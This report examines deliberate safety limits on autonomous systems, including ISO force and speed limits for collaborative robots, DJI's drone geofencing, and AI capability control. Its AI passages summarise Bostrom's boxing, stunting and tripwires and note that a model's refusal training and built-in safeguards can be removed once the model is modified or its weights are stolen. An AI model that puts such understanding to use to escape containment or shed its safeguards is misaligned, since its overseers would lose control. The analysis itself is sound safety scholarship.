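# Deliberately limiting the capability of autonomous systems for safety

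## What counts as a deliberate cap on capability

Designers who follow ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, must keep the speed of a powered pallet truck compatible with walking if a worker steers it on foot, even though a motor could easily make the truck outrun its operator. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces this rule from the 2010 international text.

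A capability cap is a specified limit, set for safety, that keeps a system less capable than its builder could have made it. Engineers slow industrial robots that work beside people, keep drones away from airports, limit the dose an automated insulin pump can deliver, and make some weapons wait for a person's approval before firing. AI companies have recently begun to hold back some of their own models' abilities.

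That definition has three conditions. First, the builder must have been able to supply more capability. Second, somebody must have specified the limit precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the system stays within it. The limit can be a number, a list of tasks, a boundary on a map or a step that needs a person's consent. Third, the reason for the limit must be safety, and this condition causes most of the difficulty in practice.

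### What the definition leaves out

A technical shortfall is easy to mistake for a cap, but it disappears when the engineering improves, whereas a cap stays until somebody decides to lift it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre observed in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025) that general AI systems had mostly behaved like tools, taking few actions of their own, "partly by design, but largely because" they lacked the competence for more. Only the part that came from design could be a cap. Companies were already turning towards agents (AI systems that take actions themselves) at the time, and the leading models now routinely work as agents, so any safety that came from their earlier incompetence did not last long.

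A cap changes what the machine itself does, whereas a guard, such as a steel cage around a press, keeps hands out and leaves the press as strong and fast as before. An interlock that stops the press when someone opens the gate is a borderline case. It changes the press's behaviour, but only for that moment, and the press still has its full power in normal production, so the interlock counts as a guard.

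Manufacturers also hold features back to sell a more expensive model, sometimes using the same parts in both versions and a software setting to distinguish them. A safety cap can use the same mechanism, so a fair test is what would persuade the maker to lift the limit. The limit is a pricing decision if the maker would lift it for payment, and probably a safety cap if the maker would lift it given evidence that the stronger machine would be safe. Many limits are partly for pricing and partly for safety.

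The remaining boundary separates limiting a system from giving it good goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew it in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling AI far more capable than people. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, reproduce Bostrom's list of methods, which fall into two classes: capability control, which restricts what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Capability control has four members:

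- Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through an approved channel.
- Incentive methods place it in surroundings that reward good behaviour.
- Stunting puts constraints on its cognitive capabilities, or on its ability to affect key internal processes.
- Tripwires are diagnostic tests that trigger a shutdown when they detect dangerous activity.

Stunting is the closest match to a capability cap. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes it as running the AI on inferior hardware, which is the crudest version. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) gives a more elaborate example, in which a fictional company lets the abilities of its AI, Emma, grow in small increments and rolls back any gain that exceeds the increment. The company also impairs Emma's capacity for self-improvement from the outset but enhances its memory and processing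 speed, so a stunted system can still have some abilities above the ordinary. The paper examines whether such treatment could wrong Emma. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group discussion, attributes to Bostrom the more practical objection that the right amount of stunting is hard to find.

The other three methods fit less well. A tripwire works like the interlock on the press, and an incentive doesn't change the system's abilities. Boxing is mostly a guard, though a narrow enough channel does limit what the system can affect. One of the motivation methods, which Bostrom termed domesticity, is harder to classify. It means designing a system's motives so that its ambitions and activities stay small. This report counts it as goal design, even though the outcome might look just like a cap on scope, because nothing else would limit the system if its motives turned out wrong.

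### Four things an engineer can cap

A cap can act along four dimensions, three of which come from Aguirre's analysis of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving. Generality is the range of tasks and situations it can handle. Intelligence is how well it performs cognitive tasks, including how far it can learn. Aguirre sees the danger in systems that are high in all three at once, and would use law and limits on computing power to keep AI from reaching that combination.

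Existing systems can have autonomy, generality or capability without the other two. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre cites a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable; a small language model, which is general but neither autonomous nor very capable; and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, which is extremely capable but only at one game. An engineer can therefore make a system safe by limiting one of these properties while leaving another high, so AlphaGo's skill at Go did not need a cap.

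Each dimension has its own typical form of cap:

- On autonomy, the usual device is a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot take the critical action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, a looser arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- On generality, a designer can fix the list of tasks. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, distinguish a "menu system", which has a fixed repertoire, from a general system, which has none. A designer can also restrict the operating envelope, the places, speeds and conditions in which the system may work.
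- On intelligence, a designer can bound the computation available to the system or stop it learning after release. An algorithm that does not change unless its maker issues a new version is a locked algorithm.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that limiting a system's computations also narrows the tasks it can undertake, and that a ban on learning outside the laboratory would rule out many applications, such as personal assistants that adapt to their users.

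Aguirre's three dimensions omit physical power (the force, speed, reach or dose a system can deliver), which engineers have capped most often. Under ISO 12100, designers should consider limiting the force that moves a part, and limiting the mass or velocity of moving parts and hence their kinetic energy. Reducing velocity is more effective than reducing mass by the same proportion, because kinetic energy is proportional to mass but to the square of velocity. Halving the speed of a robot's arm cuts the energy it carries into a collision to a quarter, whereas halving its mass only halves that energy.

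Physical power also has the advantage that anyone with the right instrument can measure it, but limiting it is a weaker safety measure when the machine is clever. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the link between physical harm and a system's physical properties trivial, but add that a system could use objects around it as tools and so have more effect than its own body would suggest. A force limit on a welding robot does not have to allow for such tool use.

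### Removing an ability and blocking its use

A specified limit must also be enforced, and the pallet truck can illustrate the four enforcement layers. Its maker can leave out the ability to go fast by fitting a motor too weak to exceed walking pace. If the motor is strong, the maker can limit speed in hardware, using a mechanical governor, or in software, by writing a maximum speed into the controller. The warehouse can instead set a rule forbidding staff to drive the truck fast. A clause in a supplier's contract works in the same way.

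Only the weak motor makes the machine unable to go faster. The governor, the software setting and the rule block the use of speed it still has. To get that speed back, someone would have to replace the weak motor, but could adjust the governor with a spanner, change the software setting with a password, or break the rule.

The same distinction changes what a developer has to prove about an AI model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) concerns safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A developer might argue that a model cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. If the model can cause such harm, the developer must argue instead that restrictions prevent it, that nobody will modify the model to get around those restrictions, and that nobody will steal its weights (the numbers that make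 up a trained model). The last two claims are about what people will do, and they must stay true for as long as the model exists.

The paper gives training a model to refuse dangerous requests as an example of inherent incapacity. That seems too generous, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. Keep the Future Human warns that a powerful model's built-in safety measures can probably be removed once the model is open to general modification. Refusal training blocks a use of the capability, so it is more like a controller setting that limits a motor than like a weak motor.

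Machine designers have long had to plan for tampering. The text that Standards Malaysia adopted advises against letting users reprogram a machine's application software and suggests storing it in memory that cannot be rewritten. If a job requires reprogramming, locks or passwords should restrict access to the safety functions. Designers must also estimate how strong the incentive to defeat a protective measure will be, since people may want to defeat one that slows production or that they do not accept as suitable. A cap on capability will often give them at least one of these reasons, because it withholds something the machine could otherwise do.

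### The order of measures in ISO 12100

Behind these provisions is a ranking. ISO 12100 obliges designers to apply protective measures in three steps:

1. They eliminate the hazard, or reduce its risk, through the design of the machine itself. This is inherently safe design.
2. Where design cannot practicably do enough, they add safeguards such as fences, interlocks and sensors that detect a person.
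3. They tell users about whatever risk remains, through warnings, instructions and training requirements.

A warning must not replace a design change or a guard that the designer could have provided. The measures are ranked in this order because protection inherent in the machine will probably keep working, whereas even good safeguards break down or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. An earlier edition (ISO, 2003) gave the same reason in almost the same words. The reasoning is based on experience with a very wide range of machines rather than on accident figures.

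Many caps on physical power are part of the design step, but they must leave the machine enough power to do its job. For radiation, for example, the advice is to limit power to the lowest level sufficient for the machine to function properly. A saw has to be able to cut, so its designer soon has to rely on a guard instead of further limits on power.

It is not fully settled whether a speed limit in the control system counts as inherently safe design or as safeguarding. The 2010 edition treats it as inherently safe design and gives the walking-speed rule as an example. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision, moves the requirements for control systems to the safeguarding step. It defines inherently safe design as a change to the machine made without guards or protective devices, and it counts a device that enforces a speed limit as a protective device. National bodies voted that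 draft down in October 2025, and according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, a third draft went out for public comment in August 2026. The rejected draft has a point. A truck with a limiter is still capped, but it could go faster if the limiter were removed, and the case for putting design first depends on the difference between blocking a capability and not building it in.

### Three test cases

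A chess program on its "easy" setting meets two of the three conditions, because the builder could have supplied a stronger opponent and the setting specifies how much weaker this one should be. It is not a capability cap, however, because it exists to keep people from losing every game, not for safety. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi, 2018) proposes something very similar as a safety measure, deliberately limiting an AI on a given task so that it matches human ability and does not exceed it by several orders of magnitude. A laboratory that did this would be capping capability. Its code could be the same as the chess program's, in which case inspecting the software would not show whether the limit was a capability cap.

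A rental scooter whose controller cuts the power at 20 km/h has a deliberate cap if the motor could go faster and somebody chose that limit to prevent injuries. The cap still counts if the company complies only because a city requires it, since the relevant motive is that of whoever set the limit. If the scooter tops out at 20 km/h because the company bought the cheapest motor, the limit is a shortfall. If the company chose a small motor to keep riders at a safe speed, the limit is a deliberate cap, and riders would find it much harder to undo than a limit set by the controller.

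The drone is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose it can find and attack a target alone, but its operators use it only with a person's approval of each strike. The builder has supplied the autonomy, so the limit lies in how the armed force operates the drone. This is a cap on autonomy if an order or a software lock requires the approval in order to prevent wrongful attacks, but not if approval is only a crew's habit, because then nobody has specified a limit. A required approval is still a cap, rather than a shortfall in capability, when the operators doubt how well the drone would attack alone, because they are choosing not to use an ability it has. If only a written order enforces that choice, a commander can quickly reverse it.

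Whether something meets the definition is only part of what one needs to know about it. Other useful questions are what motivated the limit, how precisely its designers specified it, which layer enforces it, and whether it held when customers, competitors or an enemy gave someone a reason to lift it. A limit that nobody has wanted to exceed has not been tested in this way, and raising a limit after good evidence of safety is different from dropping it because a rival did.

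## Force and speed limits on industrial robots

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, assemble and move parts in factories. For decades, most worked behind fences because they were strong and fast and could not detect people in their way. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, could handle parts weighing up to 500 pounds (about 227 kg) at high speed, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article by the American standards body ANSI. It first went into practical use in a General Motors die-casting factory.

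A fence keeps people away from a robot without limiting what the robot can do. Fencing suits a plant that makes the same car body for years, but not a small firm whose products change every few weeks. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace the rise of "cobots" over the past two decades. These lighter arms with rounded edges work beside people and need less setting up, so small firms can afford to automate short production runs. The review also cites research in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to 50% compared with people working alone.

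Without a fence, nobody can rule out a collision between a robot and a person. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore sets the more modest aim of keeping the strain on the person's body low and tolerable when a collision happens. The cap serves this aim, and to specify it, engineers had to decide how hard a robot may hit somebody.

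### A separate limit for each part of the body

The simplest approach is to set one speed limit for every robot. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, still includes such a limit. Its 2025 edition requires every robot application to have a reduced-speed function that holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) criticises the final draft of that edition for treating any contact below this speed as safe. A single speed limit does not account for the robot's weight or whether it hits a hand or a face.

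ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 to supplement the standard, is more precise. It describes four ways for people and robots to share a space:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in its space.
- In hand guiding, a person moves the arm by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches.
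- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person while moving, but only within set limits on force and pressure.

Power and force limiting caps a robot's physical power. It has to restrict the robot's speed before any contact because, according to *A General Safety Framework*, robots that stop when they sense a collision react too slowly to do much about the first spike in force. Stopping mainly reduces the pressure that follows, when the arm may be pinning somebody.

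### The contact formula

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, set out the formula that converts a limit on force into a limit on speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R, and m_R = M/2 + m_L.

- v_max is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
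- F_max is the largest permitted force on the body part, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre. The model treats flesh as a spring.
- m_H is the effective mass of the body part in kilograms, meaning the share of the person's mass that takes part in the collision.
- m_R is the effective mass of the robot, in kilograms.
- M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts, and m_L is the mass of its load, including the tool and the workpiece.
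- μ is the reduced mass, a single figure that combines m_H and m_R.

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula by modeling the collision as a moving mass (the robot) hitting a stationary mass (the body part) with a spring between them. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum determines that speed, which implies that the two masses have together lost ½μv² of kinetic energy to the spring, where v is the robot's speed before contact. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k), so setting F to its permitted maximum and equating the two energies gives v_max.

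The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so a rebound afterward doesn't change the maximum force. ISO/TS 15066 and some earlier papers assume a fully inelastic collision, in which the bodies don't rebound. Zanella and colleagues show that the same limit follows without this assumption, which real collisions rarely satisfy.

A robot with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load has an effective mass of 20/2 + 5 = 15 kg. For a brief contact with someone's chest, the specification allows a force of 280 N and gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. The reduced mass of the robot and chest is then about 10.9 kg, and the robot may move at up to 0.54 m/s, well below walking pace.

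Doubling the moving parts to 40 kg raises the robot's effective mass to 25 kg and the reduced mass to about 15.4 kg. The speed limit falls by only about a sixth, to 0.45 m/s, because it varies inversely with the square root of the reduced mass, and a person who is free to move back absorbs less of a heavy robot's energy than its weight would suggest. By this formula, even an extremely heavy robot could approach a chest at 0.28 m/s. Halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed.

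The next table shows the formula's results for the same robot, which has an effective mass of 15 kg, and six of the body regions in the specification. A contact is brief if it lasts less than half a second.

| Body region | Sustained force limit (N) | Brief force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed, brief contact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
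| Lower legs | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.56 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |

These figures support the complaint about a single speed, because for this robot 250 mm/s is nearly twice what the formula permits near a face and less than a fifth of what it permits near a hand.

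The hand's high limit depends on the hand being free to move away. If the robot traps it against a table, the specification lowers the force limit to the sustained figure of 140 N, which gives a speed limit of 0.67 m/s, but leaves the hand's effective mass at 0.6 kg. Zanella and colleagues argue that a trapped hand cannot recoil and should therefore count as infinitely heavy, which would reduce this robot's speed limit to 0.13 m/s. They conclude that the ISO method may underestimate the risk of trapping, with the largest gaps for the neck, arms and hands. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the formula, since hands are what people put into a robot's workspace.

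The estimate of the robot's own mass, half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, is also rough. It is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. In some postures it is too low, and the speed limit then allows a harder impact than intended.

### The pain experiments

DGUV's research institute drafted the first provisional force limits for each part of the body, using published data on injuries from external force. The insurers then commissioned the University of Mainz to measure pain thresholds.

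Researchers in Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They slowly pressed a small plunger against each point and recorded the force and pressure at which the person began to feel pain. Their measurements, together with earlier German recommendations, became the limits for each body region in ISO/TS 15066. The sustained force limits run from 65 N on the face to 220 N on the thighs and knees.

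A robot's initial impact is much faster than the slow press of a plunger. Earlier research had suggested that tissue tolerates short loads better than long ones, so for brief contact the specification doubles the slow-pressing limits everywhere except the face, skull and forehead. The 280 N limit for the chest is one of these doubled values. DGUV describes such multipliers as estimates and has since worked with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation on impact tests to check them.

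Pain is a practical measure because volunteers can report it without being harmed. Data on mild injury are scarce, and Zanella and colleagues note that existing estimates come mainly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, none of which reliably shows when living tissue starts to bruise. If pain always begins before injury, a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

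Some evidence supports that margin. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, cite earlier work in which the first signs of injury needed about three times the force of slight pain. They add that nobody has fully explained how the two thresholds are related. Pain thresholds also vary with age, sex and body mass. Older people generally have lower thresholds, and younger women generally have lower thresholds than men of the same age, so a limit based on an average would hurt some workers more than others.

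Their own experiment raises a further problem. They pressed three square plungers, with sides of 7, 14 and 24 mm, against six places on the arms and hands of 11 men. An experimenter turned a crank to raise the force by about 5 N per second, and each man moved a switch when he felt slight pain. Just above the elbow, the average force at which pain began did not rise steadily with plunger size. It was 20 N with the small plunger, 64 N with the medium one and 32 N with the large one.

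All three averages are far below the 150 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the upper arm and elbow in sustained contact. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the specification also limits pressure, and that limit is stricter when a small or sharp object makes contact. The sample was also small, and the experimenter could not increase the force steadily by hand. Still, a robot that met only the force limit could plainly hurt some people.

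The large plunger had nearly three times the area of the medium one but caused pain at half the force. This conflicts with the reasoning of Zanella and colleagues that the permitted force grows in proportion to the contact area, so that doubling the area would let a robot move twice as fast. Lucas and colleagues suspect that the load shifts from the skin to deeper tissue, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Until the mechanism is understood, I would be wary of raising a robot's speed just because its surface is broader.

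Other researchers have tried to improve on the Mainz measurements. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) used impacts instead of slow pressing, testing 90 Korean men at 15 body sites. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) returned to slow pressing with 40 men, and measured the start of pain separately from the most a person could bear. Like the 2026 study, both tested only men, so they can't show whether the limits protect women equally well.

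### What changed in the 2025 standard

ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) says the revision took nearly eight years. The new edition moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2, which covers complete robot applications. According to Zanella and colleagues, it carried over the method and limits for power and force limiting unchanged.

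The new edition also divides robots into two classes. According to *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025), a commentary from the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, a Class I robot has a mass of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. Class II covers all other robots, including the great majority of industrial ones. The 50 N limit is lower than even the 65 N that the specification permits on a face, and the standard prescribes a test for measuring the force.

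A Class I robot is safer mainly because it is small and weak. A Class II robot may depend on its control system to limit its force and speed, so the standard sets stricter requirements for that system. Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function by "performance level", from a (lowest) to e (highest). IBF Solutions reports that Class I robots usually need only level b, whereas the default for the reduced-speed function in a robot application is level d.

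Earlier editions required level d for all safety functions. The 2025 edition leaves the force limits unchanged but sets a default level for each function and lets a designer depart from it after a more thorough risk assessment. This makes the rules more flexible, and it also lets a company that wants a cheaper control system argue for a lower level.

The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements to protect limits set in software. Taczała lists possible measures, such as authentication for the safety configuration and the ability to close communication ports.

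On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed both parts of the standard as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive. A robot that follows them is now legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. Compliance is still voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not follow the standard has to prove safety in some other way.

### The cost in speed

A robot that follows the limits is often slow. Zanella and colleagues calculated permitted speeds for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research and assembly arm, with no tool attached. When the controller has data showing the arm's posture, which body part it might hit and that nothing can trap the person, the average limit is about 2.2 m/s for a hand, 1.5 m/s for a chest and 0.2 m/s for a face.

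Most factories don't have sensors that can supply this information, so their engineers must assume that the robot could hit a person's face and trap the person, and they use the standard's rough estimate of the robot's mass. The speed limit then drops to 0.10 m/s for every contact. A robot with full information could safely move more than ten times as fast near an arm or a torso. Much of the lost productivity therefore comes from not knowing where people are, rather than from the force limits themselves.

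*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) measured collisions with two commercial arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, with and without padded covers. The safe speeds were in the same low range, roughly 0.2 to 0.5 m/s. For the padded arms, a version of the formula that accounted for the covers' softness predicted the results better than the original.

Engineers can recover some of the speed without changing the limits by padding the arm, building it lighter, or choosing postures in which less of its mass contributes to an impact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as though it had less mass, so that the formula permits a higher speed. The arm's real mass stays the same, though, so safety depends on the controller working correctly during the impact.

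The most common solution, speed and separation monitoring, slows the robot only when somebody is near. The robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it, so the necessary gap includes the distance the person walks while the system detects them and brakes. If someone walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot takes half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 m. The engineer must add the robot's own travel and a margin for sensor error to that distance. A faster robot takes longer to brake, so it needs a larger gap.

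Universal Robots, the manufacturer of the UR10e, equips its arms with a controller that stores two sets of limits, "normal" and "reduced". A laser scanner monitors the surrounding floor, and when a person enters the zone, the controller either switches to the reduced limits or stops the robot. The controller can restore the normal limits once the person has left. The cap on physical power is therefore conditional, and its reliability depends on the scanner.

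### Whether the limits held

The numerical limits have not changed so far. ISO reviewed and confirmed ISO/TS 15066 in 2022, and the 2025 edition kept its values. Companies had plenty of opportunity to push for higher limits. Nelson Shea (2025) reports in *Warning! Explicit Content* that most of the 160 members of the expert group behind the revision come from industry. She led the group while working for Universal Robots.

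But the limits have perhaps not been under much pressure to change, because a company that needs more speed can buy a faster robot and go back to fencing people out, so it has little reason to campaign for a higher force limit. Taczała describes cobots that work behind mechanical barriers. He also says that the cobots on the market are slower than ordinary industrial robots even with their force control switched off, though his employer sells the faster kind and has an interest in this comparison.

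It is much less certain whether the limits have prevented injuries. Lucas and colleagues list possible harms from cobots that range from pain and bruising to amputation and, in extreme cases, death. Pain studies and collision models can't show how often these harms occur. Estimating that would require accident records that separate robots working under the limits from fenced robots, along with the hours people spend near each. The argument that the limits work therefore depends on the laboratory evidence, despite its weaknesses.

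A compliant arm can also carry a dangerous tool. In a 2016 talk covered by Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea asked whether a "wimpy" robot handling a knife could be acceptable in a shared workspace. A force that would only press a padded arm against someone's skin could drive a blade into it. Universal Robots' *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* makes the same point with an arm that welds with a blow torch one day and picks up parts with a soft suction cup the next. It concludes that "a robot in itself is never safe".

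ISO (2025) applied this lesson in the new edition by dropping the term "collaborative robot". The standard now uses "collaborative" only for an application, which includes the robot, its tool, the workpiece and the task. This puts much of the responsibility on the integrator, the company that installs the robot and sets its limits. If a factory later fits a sharper gripper, it changes the hazard even at the same speed settings, so it needs to assess the risk again.

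### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots fit this system of limits poorly. The published scope of Part 2 excludes hazards from the movement of mobile platforms. It also excludes consumer products and any place open to the public. The standard can cover a humanoid's arms while it handles parts in a factory, but not the hazards of its walking, and it doesn't apply to a humanoid in a home. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots.

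The usual ways of enforcing these limits also work less well on robots that walk. An arm bolted to the floor can safely stop in place, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone, and limiting the speed of its joints does not limit how fast it falls.

Figure AI, a Californian company, builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that it dismissed him in September, days after he complained in writing about safety. According to the suit, he had warned executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

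According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Gruendel also alleges that impact tests on the company's F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash three-quarters of an inch deep in a stainless-steel refrigerator door. Notebookcheck gives the depth as a quarter of an inch. It also reports his claims that executives treated his concerns as "obstacles" and that the company had asked him to prepare a safety roadmap for prospective investors.

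Figure AI disputes this account. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). As of December 2026, the claims had not gone to trial.

If the claim about the impact tests is true, it would not by itself show that Figure AI broke a limit. Many fenced industrial robots could also kill a person, and a strong robot can still operate under a force limit. The important questions are how much force the robot can exert when people are near and what keeps that force within the limit. ISO/TS 15066 allows 130 N on the skull and forehead, which is based on pain and is far below the force that would break bone. But that limit was written for factories, and Figure AI also intends its robots for homes. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, says the company would start selling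 to consumers only after it has proven the robots safe and reliable.

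## Travel limits on drones and automated cars

Unlike an industrial arm bolted to the floor, drones and automated cars can travel to places that no engineer has inspected, so makers and regulators often limit where they may go and how fast. Together these limits make up the machine's operating envelope.

Limiting where a machine can operate lets it stay fully capable wherever mistakes do little harm. A camera drone hovers as steadily beside a runway as over a field, but authorities keep it away from the runway because a mistake there could damage an airliner. Making the drone clumsier instead would make it fly worse everywhere, and probably make it more dangerous over the field too.

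Unlike a weak motor, which keeps a pallet truck slow wherever it is, a limit on where a vehicle can travel has the drawback of depending on accurate information. A drone can stay out of an airport only if its software has the right position and a correct map, and an error in either could let it in or block a lawful flight.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI held 70% of the world drone market in 2024, according to Gates in *Legal Report*. It introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, when there were few formal rules for consumer drones. DJI (2025) describes them as a voluntary feature meant to stop customers from straying into restricted airspace around airports, prisons and government buildings.

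Geofencing limits where a drone can fly. The drone works out its position from GPS satellites, and the software compares that position with a map of restricted areas. Leswing (2015), in *Why Your Drone Can’t Fly Near Airports Anymore*, explains that if the drone was in or near a restricted area, the app warned the pilot and the drone would not enter. Hunterbrook Media's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* adds that a drone inside a zone would not take off, one approaching from outside slowed down and hovered at the border, and one already flying inside landed automatically.

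DJI enforced this capability cap in software. It worked against careless or uninformed pilots, but someone determined to fly over a prison could buy another brand or build a drone from parts.

At first, drone owners could decline limits on where their drones flew. In January 2015 a government employee crashed a drone, believed to be a DJI Phantom, in the grounds of the White House. Within days DJI brought forward an update that disabled flights over Washington and restricted them around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune's *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash* (2015) notes that most owners did not have to install the update, and that those who refused would miss only later features.

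Pressure for stricter limits grew that summer. Drones flew close to airliners at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport on three consecutive days, and Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America, but it stalled. In November DJI announced a "mandatory" update for its Phantom, Inspire and Matrice drones in the United States and Europe, starting in December. The update added live data from the mapping company AirMap on temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums. Leswing quotes Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer specialising in drones, who thought the industry was responding to regulators' concerns and might "hold off on draconian legislation". DJI's cap was voluntary, but the company had reason to think a law might follow if it did nothing.

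The new system, GEO (Geospatial Environment Online), was in public testing by January 2016 (Schroth, 2016, *DJI releases public beta of GEO*).

### How users unlocked a zone

Some people had good reasons to fly in restricted zones. An airline might want to inspect its parked aircraft, and a fire brigade might need to look at a burning building near an airport. GEO therefore let users with verified accounts temporarily unlock some zones. In the 2015 version, they registered with a phone number and a credit card, which did little to establish that a flight was safe but presumably made it harder to fly anonymously.

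DJI (2018) let software developers build this unlocking into their own apps for areas it called authorization zones. For the strictest zones, pilots had to apply to DJI, wait for an employee to review the application and then obtain an unlocking licence. *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, a guide for emergency services, provides a model application letter for agencies to put on their letterhead. The letter includes a declaration that certified pilots would conduct every flight.

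Someone has to decide when to allow exceptions to a cap, and in this case a private company did. As governments developed their own systems for approving flights, pilots could get official permission to fly and still have a drone that would not take off.

### From refusal to warnings

DJI began to dismantle the system in Europe. In January 2024, it announced that it would replace its own zone data with maps from national aviation authorities, starting with ten countries that included Germany, France and the United Kingdom (DJI, 2024). Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining countries under the European aviation regulator in January 2025. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* confirms that the change in Europe also meant pilots would get only warnings.

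The same change took effect in the United States on 13 January 2025. Former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), where pilots received an alert but could keep flying. Pilots could remove the limit from a drone they already owned by connecting the app to the internet and tapping "Update".

DJI mainly argued that the operator should have control of a flight because aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for it. It also pointed to Remote ID, a system in which drones broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate, making it easier for authorities to find a pilot who breaks the rules. DJI added that in the decade since 2013, regulators had chosen Remote ID, automated flight approvals and training over compulsory geofencing.

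DJI's practical complaints are more persuasive. It had based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match the FAA's map, which left pilots unsure where they could fly. A pilot could get instant FAA approval for a flight near an airport and still have to wait for DJI's manual review, a delay that could matter a great deal to a rescue team. DJI also had a financial reason for the change, which would save it staffing costs, as The Verge's *DJI explains why it won’t stop drones from flying* reports.

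DJI's claim that GEO was always "an educational - not an enforcement - tool" is hard to accept. In 2015 the company said that a drone "will, by default, not fly into or take off in" sensitive locations. A system that stops a drone from taking off is enforcing a restriction, even if it allows exceptions.

Some observers suspected a political motive because the US government was considering a ban on DJI's products. The company denied this and said it had planned the American change months earlier. The European rollout began a year before the American one, which supports that account.

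### The critics and the Los Angeles collision

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, was among the critics. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He worried most about pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. Blocking flights automatically helps these pilots most, since a warning works only if the pilot reads it and takes it seriously.

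Remote ID is also a weaker substitute for geofencing than DJI implies. It helps the authorities trace a pilot, usually after the flight has gone wrong, whereas a geofence stops the flight. And owners of drones lighter than 250 g can switch Remote ID off.

Critics could point to a collision days before the American change, when a DJI drone of under 250 g hit a Super Scooper, an aircraft that was dropping water on the Los Angeles wildfires. The impact damaged the wing and grounded the aircraft for a time. The drone may not have been broadcasting its identity, and the FBI said it would have to find the pilot by "investigative means".

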